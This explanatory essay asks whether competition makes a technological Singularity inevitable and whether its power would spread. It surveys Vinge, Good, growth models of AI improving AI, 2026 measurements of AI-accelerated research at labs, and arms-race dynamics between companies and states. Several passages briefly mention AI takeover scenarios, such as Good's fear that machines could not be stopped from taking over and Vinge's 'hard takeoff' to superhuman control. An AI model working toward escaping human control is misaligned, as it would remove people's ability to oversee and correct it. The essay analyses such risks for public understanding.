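# Is a technological Singularity inevitable under competition, and how would its power spread?

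## The two claims and where they come from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than humans drive change so fast that earlier ways of predicting it fail. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its present form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Most of the paper is about what such a period would be like, but one short passage is about whether anybody could prevent it. In that passage, Vinge (1993) wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

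Vinge's reason was competition. He thought the advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", was so compelling that a law or custom against an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

People often add the more comforting claim that the first owners of such machines would keep their advantage only briefly, because the technology would soon reach everyone. Vinge did not argue for this, and it needs different evidence.

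### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway self-improvement at the centre of Vinge's argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would do it better than people and could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now means AI systems improving AI systems at a rising pace, which is the usual proposed cause of a Singularity.

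Writers today would call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human. Good thought the gap between the two was small. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

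He called the explosion unquestionable, but his premises do not establish that. They do not specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each takes to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 1 per cent better than itself, and every later gain is a tenth of the one before. Each machine would then be better than its maker, but none would ever be much more than 1.1 per cent better than the first.

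Good also thought the machine was more likely than not to arrive before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he was right to bet on very large artificial neural networks, which AI developers now build.

In 1965 Good was mostly hopeful. He opened by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. He added the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who obtained some of Good's papers after Good's death, quotes a biographical note from 1998. By then Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Vinge proposed the same mechanism, but Good stated it in a single autobiographical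 sentence and gave no argument for it, so it should not count for much as independent support.

### What Vinge left open

The word "singularity" was already in use. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technological progress approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared our chance of imagining what lies beyond the singularity to a flatworm's chance of imagining opera.

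His famous sentence is a conditional, and one can write it as a product:

P(Singularity) = P(it is possible) × P(it happens, given that it is possible)

Vinge thought that if superhuman machines are possible, competition would almost certainly lead to the Singularity, but he left open whether they are possible. Someone who accepts his argument about competition, but sees only a 60 per cent chance that such machines are possible, should give the Singularity about a 60 per cent chance.

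Vinge had several reasons for leaving open whether a Singularity would happen. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought does things no algorithm can do, and the philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Vinge granted that if either was right, there might never be a Singularity. He probably conceded too much to Searle, since a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would still set off runaway improvement.

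The other doubt was about hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the hardware of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to flatten in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work it required. In a July 2010 conference talk, Vinge (2010) judged that hardware was still on track.

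Vinge came to think that software was the better objection. In notes from 2003, which appear in the 2013 reprint of *Technological Singularity*, he offered a half-serious law that the best achievable effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, each doubling of hardware power would add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in machines. Vinge gave no data for the law. He suggested watching the fate of large software projects and the use of methods borrowed from biology, which might let people teach machines that they could not engineer piece by piece. Developers now train large neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so by his own test the software objection is weaker than it was.

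In his 2007 talk, Vinge described a failure in which big software projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers slow down even though they haven't reached a physical limit. Competition pushes a technology forward only while the next step is profitable, so Vinge's claim about rivalry requires profitable products at most stages of development, as well as a prize at the end.

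By 2005, Vinge was more doubtful that the Singularity would happen. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called it "not at all a sure thing" and "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario", counting events such as nuclear war as catastrophes. He still thought there were very good arguments against the usefulness of banning research.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He committed to these dates after a correspondent pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. He repeated them in 2003 and 2010, and as of December 2026 the window has about four years left. The dates are based on the trend in computer hardware, and the argument from competition does not imply any date.

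Vinge also argued that a Singularity is likely because there are many ways to reach it. Besides AI, he listed computer networks that become intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. In 2010 he counted hundreds of thousands of researchers on such projects, many of them unaware of where the work might lead. Having many routes makes a ban harder to draw up, but it is a weaker argument that one of them must succeed, because the routes are not independent. By Vinge's own account, all four depend on better hardware, the biological one indirectly.

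### Room for choice

Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but immediately added that "we are the initiators." He argued that small actions can trigger very large changes, and that people could still set the initial conditions to make the result less hostile to them. In 2003 he linked their ability to do this to the speed of the transition. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, so planning is close to hopeless. A "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century, which lets people experiment as they go. He most feared a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states, with decades' worth of espionage compressed into the final hours.

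This is in tension with another passage of the 1993 essay. Vinge considered building safety rules into the machine's mind but rejected the idea. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the dangerous version. Competition that strong ought to rule out careful initial conditions as well. If it instead leaves people enough freedom to choose a safer start, they might also be free to wait. Vinge did not say how much freedom he thought there was, and much of the later argument depends on that.

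Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, but in 1998 he was enthusiastic about it. He wrote then that the Singularity happens to every civilisation that doesn't die out first, and would happen to ours. He allowed that perhaps one species in a thousand is built to last a long time before its Singularity, but he denied that humans could make themselves into such a species and warned that trying would make extinction more likely. His claim covers all civilisations, but only one has been observed, and its outcome is still unknown. Vinge replied that he found the idea appealing. He also observed that pairing "this is good" with "this is bound to happen" had helped many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true, and he recommended checking events against the scenarios as they unfolded.

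### From a runaway to a household

The diffusion claim is that any advantage the first owners of very powerful AI have will pass to ordinary people within years, as the advantages of telephones and computers did. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is its best-known proponent.

Vinge (1993) was less sure that the Singularity's power would be distributed well. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, he worried that amplifying the intelligence of individual people "creates a rather sinister elite", and he expected truly productive work to be done by an ever smaller fraction of humanity.

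Put end to end, the two claims need seven things to be true:

1. AI can speed up AI research enough to produce a runaway.
2. Rival companies and states have reason to press on.
3. No single developer's restraint stops the rest.
4. No agreement among them holds.
5. The winner's lead is temporary.
6. The capability becomes cheap.
7. Cheap capability gives people power.

The inevitability claim needs the first four and the diffusion claim needs the last three. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the first four would all hold about 41 per cent of the time and all seven about 21 per cent. This calculation is only meant to discourage accepting the list too quickly. It can also understate the chance of a Singularity, which might come by one of Vinge's other routes, or from a developer with no rivals who builds the machine out of curiosity or greed.

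Premises 3 and 4 are easy to conflate, and Vinge conflated them. The claim that one country's ban merely lets another country get the technology first is about acting alone. His remark about all the governments of the world is about acting jointly, and it needs its own support. If every government forbade the work, the "someone else" could be a government that cheats or a private group that hides. Those are different problems, and how serious they are depends on how easily inspectors could find the work. A company can consistently believe that its own pause would achieve nothing and that a pause binding everybody would achieve a lot.

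In this report, developers are in a race when they move faster, or take more risk, than they would without a rival. Two companies selling similar products are not in a race merely because both are working hard. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival if it chooses to. If any developer gained such an advantage, premise 5 would fail unless that developer chose to let the others catch up.

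Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else. The lag is the time a capability takes to reach a given group after it first appears, and the gap is the difference in capability between two groups at one moment. A lag can shrink while the gap widens. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year and households are five years behind, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 32. If capability grows tenfold a year and households are two years behind, the factor is 100. For AI, the comparison usually starts from frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Open-weight models help shorten the lag because their trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

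The two claims are also in some tension, because rivals race hardest when coming first brings a large advantage, while diffusion is most reassuring when that advantage doesn't last. They can both be true, since a company may fight for two years of profit and a state may fear even a short period of weakness. But anyone who argues that the advantage is both overwhelming and brief needs to explain why rivals would not simply wait.

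### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call the Singularity inevitable may mean that nothing anyone could do would prevent it. Yudkowsky meant this in 1998, with extinction as the exception, and Vinge's "it will" amounts to the same claim if a Singularity is possible. This claim is very strong, because a single workable means of prevention would refute it, even if nobody used it.

Others mean that competition will probably lead to a Singularity unless people act together. Someone who holds this view can accept that a well-inspected treaty would work but doubt that governments will sign one. Evidence of fierce rivalry supports this view, but it does not by itself show that a Singularity is certain, because rivals do sign arms-control treaties with each other. The most common mistake in the debate is to show that developers are under pressure and conclude that no policy could relieve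 it.

Or they may mean that the Singularity will eventually happen and that choices can only change the date. Technological determinism, which the AI company Mechanize has defended in an essay, is stricter. It holds that physical constraints and incentives, not choice, determine what gets invented and roughly when. Without an approximate date, a claim of inevitability is nearly impossible to test, because no delay counts against it. Vinge made his claim easier to test by naming 2030.

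The meaning of "inevitable" matters to a government deciding whether to seek a treaty. If the Singularity is certain, the effort is wasted. If it is likely unless people act together, the treaty may be the most important thing the government could work on. If it is only a matter of when, the treaty's value depends on how long a delay it could bring and what people would do with the time.

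## Whether AI that improves AI would produce a runaway

The claim that a Singularity is inevitable begins with Good's feedback loop, in which AI does research that produces AI better at research. Whether the loop runs away depends on how much discovery speeds up with more research effort and how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

Parts of the loop already work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has each new model try to speed up a piece of AI training code. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster training code lets a company train its next model sooner, or a larger one on the same chips. But the gains can still taper off even if every step of the loop works.

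### A simple growth model

Most recent work adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version for AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking it does per unit of computing. Then

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

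Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from the same number of researchers.

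With human researchers, L doesn't depend on A, so growth slows down unless the staff keeps growing. But if AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the stock of computing, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the sign of λ−β decides what happens. When it is positive, better software adds research labour faster than the ideas get harder. Each doubling of A then takes less time than the last, by a factor of 2^−(λ−β). Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

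| λ−β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 141% | 23 years | 75 years |

At 0.5, the doublings take 1 year, 0.71 years, 0.5 years and so on. These times add up to about 3.4 years, so A would double infinitely many times within that period. At zero, growth is exponential. At −0.5, A keeps growing forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and after a few decades the initially rapid growth looks like that of a mature industry.

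Even in the negative case, automating research could more than double the long-run pace of progress without a runaway, because the supply of chips is not fixed. If computing grows at a steady rate, the same equation implies that A eventually grows at λ/(β−λ) times that rate. With λ at 0.6 and β at 1.1, A would grow 1.2 times as fast as computing. If humans did all the research and their number grew as fast as computing, A would grow only about 0.55 times as fast as computing.

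A is also the wrong measure, in a sense, because more efficient software gives a company more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of return and arrives at a similar threshold, with an explosion only if the returns to research, written as a ratio, exceed 1. In the simple model above, that ratio is λ/β.

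### How fast ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that Good's argument needed. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he proposed that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can always design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent again, the gains do not diminish. In support, he argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person created nothing comparable.

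That evidence covers a narrow range of ability, and the premise has to hold far beyond it. The premise also doesn't specify how long each gain takes. If each 10 per cent gain takes a year, the result is ordinary exponential growth, and slower than the AI industry is used to. Chalmers treated an explosion in speed separately from an explosion in intelligence, and the kind of runaway Vinge feared needs both.

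In a 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that design tasks get harder as the designers improve, because people usually make the easy improvements first. β stands for this increase in difficulty. To rule out a runaway, the difficulty has to grow faster than the designers' output, so a β above zero isn't enough. Hanson's objection alone doesn't establish how fast the difficulty grows.

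The philosopher David Thorstad tried to support the objection with evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). One of his main pieces of evidence is a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling chip density at the historic rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad takes this as a sign that good ideas become too hard to find for self-improvement to keep accelerating.

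I̶t is worth working through the numbers.

The density of chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold, just over four doublings. Each doubling of density therefore raised the effort required by only about a fifth of a doubling, which makes β about a fifth of λ. Ideas did get harder to find, but if chips had been able to do their own research, λ−β would have been well above zero. This calculation overstates what research achieved, because chipmakers also spent far more on factories. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which would easily prevent a runaway.

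*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on the same research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology raises the rate of discovery by well under 1 per cent when the number of researchers is held fixed. Unlike better wheat, better AI can do some of the research that improves it further, so the older industries provide evidence about β but none about the effect of this extra labour.

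*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument using evidence from AI development. Between 2020 and 2025, frontier developers increased their spending on computing and data at least as fast as capability grew, which the paper treats as a refutation of Good's mechanism. But people did nearly all the research in those years, and when humans supply the labour, the model implies rising costs for any positive β, whatever the sign of λ−β.

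80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that studies of past algorithmic research leave a good chance that the ratio for AI software is above the threshold of 1, though it could be below. It also cites a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought. He thought the loop would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten, before running into other constraints.

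Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. The best reply, in Ord's paper, is that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. But the loop depends on how much better AI gets at research, and chess ratings are little evidence of that on any scale.

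His argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes four fifths of the research process instantaneous and the rest still goes at its old pace, the whole process is only five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. The slow part might be experiments that need scarce chips, long training runs, or people checking results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for this by separating the gain that better AI could bring to research from the share of that gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment. It also points out that people can stay heavily involved without breaking the loop, provided they can evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently. That answers the argument where the bottleneck is human attention, but helps less where it is a shortage of chips.

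### How long one trip round the loop takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before it can do research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

If λ−β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the first four doublings take about 2.6 years in total. The equation then gives three months for the next doubling and about two for the one after that. If training and testing a successor takes three months, the equation no longer describes anything a company could do. Capability may still rise very fast, since each successor can bring a large gain, but finite gains from a finite number of successors cannot add up to infinity.

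Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions both hold. Generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense even if capability multiplies enormously with each generation. But even small, dwindling gains can be enough if the times shrink slightly faster, so that their total is finite.

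In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a scenario in which computing speeds double every two years and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This is the model above with λ−β equal to 1. In practice the doubling time cannot keep shrinking, because nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in an afternoon.

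Physics limits how far capability can rise as well as how fast. A chip of a given kind can do only so much computing per unit of energy, and the solar system has only one star to supply that energy. Ord thinks an explosion might stall well before those limits, because silicon chips or neural networks can't be improved further or because training data runs out. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability would actually become infinite. An equation that goes to infinity may still describe much of the climb well.

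In a path Ord thinks plausible, AI takes over more of the research, which shortens the generation time and raises the growth rate. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential at a new, much faster rate, then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. Growth can therefore accelerate for a long time without capability ever becoming infinite. For example, if capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the one after, and so on, it would eventually outpace every exponential but still be finite on every date.

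This weakens the mathematical picture of a Singularity more than it weakens Vinge's claim, which was about change too fast for people to predict. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Software, chips and factories

The minimum generation time depends on what the AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. AI can improve AI software, improve chip design, and help produce more chips. A software explosion happens if the software loop alone can sustain acceleration. If it can't, adding better chip technology may be enough. Otherwise, an explosion needs all three loops, including building factories and equipment.

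Some feedback loops in AI development are much faster than others. Ord roughly estimates that a company can improve the tools around a model in seconds and the main stage of its training in months, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops are also likely to run out of improvements soonest, because they change only a small part of the system. For example, an AI that keeps rewriting its own tools without changing the underlying model will probably stop getting much better after a while.

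The philosopher Max More gave more weight to the slow steps than most of Vinge's readers did. In the 1998 symposium he expected a "surge" of rapid but manageable change, because superintelligent machines would still have to work through human institutions and do physical work in the world. One reply is that a software explosion needs few institutions beyond the company that hosts it, and its researchers, code and test results can all sit in existing data centres.

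That reply answers More's point about the intelligence explosion, but a Singularity also requires change in the wider world. A company could have vastly superhuman software while hospitals, courts and power grids changed at their usual speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Some of that research would need clinical trials, prototypes or particle accelerators. More's surge is a reasonable guess for how that research would progress, though even a surge could be too fast for governments.

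### What the companies have measured

A company could measure λ−β directly by having AI do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips and timing two successive doublings of A. If the second doubling took 71 per cent as long as the first, λ−β would be 0.5. No company can do this now, because people still direct much of the research and the stock of chips grows every year. The measurements from 2026 are of other quantities and provide only indirect evidence about λ−β.

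In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, under human supervision. The estimate is evidence of how close the company is to meeting the assumption that AI supplies the research labour. It cannot establish the sign of λ−β, because the share could reach 100 per cent even if every later doubling took longer than the last. AI may also have taken over the easiest work first.

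The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of research judgement, which is a little closer to what the remaining human researchers do. Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and it matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is evidence that AI labour is getting better, but it doesn't show how much harder the problems are getting.

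The amount of code engineers write is easier to measure than research progress, but it is a poor guide to it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's effective output would have more than doubled under standard economic assumptions. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. In an October securities filing, Anthropic then reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Nobody has suggested that research sped up by nearly that much, so code volume has probably stopped tracking research output.

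Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools but judged the results unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who gain most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the benefit.

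In the most informative study, published on November 5, 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is an index combining many test scores, which has risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

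The index has known weaknesses. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A Chinese account of the study, ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes Course* (2026), adds that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times when METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

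METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR thought the risk report understated the acceleration.

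If METR is right, the loop is strong enough to show up in a whole company's progress, which is new. But the pace could double whether λ−β is positive or negative. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that λ−β is −0.5. Quadrupling the effective research labour would still double the pace of progress, because the square root of 4 is 2. The pace would then fall unless the labour kept growing. A company gets this boost once, as it replaces human researchers with AI, and while the boost lasts, it looks much like the early part of a runaway.

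METR also looked for signs that progress would soon stall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. METR was not confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The finding counts against the nearest-term version of Thorstad's bottleneck argument, but it covers only a year.

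Google DeepMind's account is harder to interpret. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the lab found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment.

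But that same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027* by The Random Archivist. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI may have started to matter more between October and November, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that it helps with many tasks without yet speeding up overall progress. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with figures. It suggests that a lab can hand over most of its coding to AI with little change in its pace, as one would expect if bottlenecks outside coding set that pace. It doesn't show that λ−β is negative, because Google's researchers had not yet handed over most of the research.

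Even good measurements of returns would leave room for doubt, because Ord points out that a runaway depends on the whole course of the relationship between capability and progress. Conditions can favour a runaway at first and not later, or the reverse. He therefore treats accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion, though limited. Measurement errors also matter most when λ−β is close to zero, where a small error can reverse its sign and produce a very different forecast.

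### What the forecasts add

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quickly revised its timelines after METR's study. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, the group expected the decisive step in 2027.

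Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call that step a Superhuman AI Researcher. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

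They first converted METR's numbers into a speed-up. Four fifths of a 90 per cent acceleration is about 72 per cent, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. They stress that this effect is much bigger than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the growth model with λ at 0.5, that speed-up would take nearly three times the research labour. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

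The group then projected forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of the AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how the group treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Those reports are a shaky basis for a forecast, since METR considered similar staff polls very weak evidence. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median was February 2027. Adding an estimate of the smaller speed-up in May pushed the dates later.

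The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on data from one company over about a year, and several use the same METR estimate. Some also assume that λ is greater than β, which the growth model leaves open, so their results cannot count as evidence for it. For instance, a simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone are enough for a runaway.

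In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He still expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and would be surprised to be wrong. The disagreement is over when AI takes over the research, and the difference is a year or so. A company that reached that point could measure how long its next few doublings of A took, which would give the first direct evidence on whether λ is greater than β. It might not publish the result, judging by how much of METR's study Anthropic withheld.

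## How rivalry between companies and between states drives development

The feedback loop continues only if someone keeps paying for chips and researchers. Vinge expected rivals to keep paying because none could risk letting another reach the Singularity first. A company that comes second loses money, but a state may fear for its survival. Great powers are also harder to restrain than companies, because no authority stands over their governments the way a government stands over the companies on its territory.

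### What companies stand to lose

AI companies have committed so much money that they need customers soon. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment. Spending on that scale means the companies expect demand, but it doesn't show that the demand exists.

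Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If a company borrows $10 billion for chips that will be worthless in five years, six idle months cost it $1 billion plus interest. A company that paused training new models could still use its chips to serve existing customers, so the pause would cost less than that at first, but it would become expensive once those customers left for a rival's newer model.

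A company that falls behind can also lose its researchers. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and that their shortage of computing power leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. An American lab that fell well behind its domestic rivals would probably have similar trouble keeping the people who could help it catch up.

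So far, though, a rich company has been able to fall behind and still compete. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that OpenAI looked far ahead of Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, yet Google was a serious rival a year and a half later. In an ordinary product market, the first company earns extra profit for a while. Coming first matters more to a company's leaders if they believe a runaway is close, because they may think nobody could catch the first company to start one.

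There is some direct evidence that rivalry makes companies hurry. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, Google's Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he called necessary to win the race to AGI.

The evidence that rivalry makes companies careless is less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) note that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligence in 2024 and reportedly never gave that team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. Competition for chips is an obvious explanation, but an internal disagreement could also have caused this.

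A law that applied to all American companies would relieve much of the pressure they put on each other. Companies that oppose such laws therefore tend to cite foreign competition. OpenAI, for example, argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's ability to compete with China.

### Why states fear falling behind

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm as well and nobody ends up safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a classic analysis of the problem in 1978. Abraham and colleagues explain that the dilemma is worst when rivals cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. This is a serious problem with AI, because the same data centre can be used to design medicines or to look for weaknesses in a rival's military networks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of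 an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

States have misjudged their rivals before, even with weapons they could count. In 1957 the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The prediction was wrong, but the fear sped up the American programme. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Policy article, compares this episode with American fears about Chinese AI. Liu and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) makes a similar comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues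 that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

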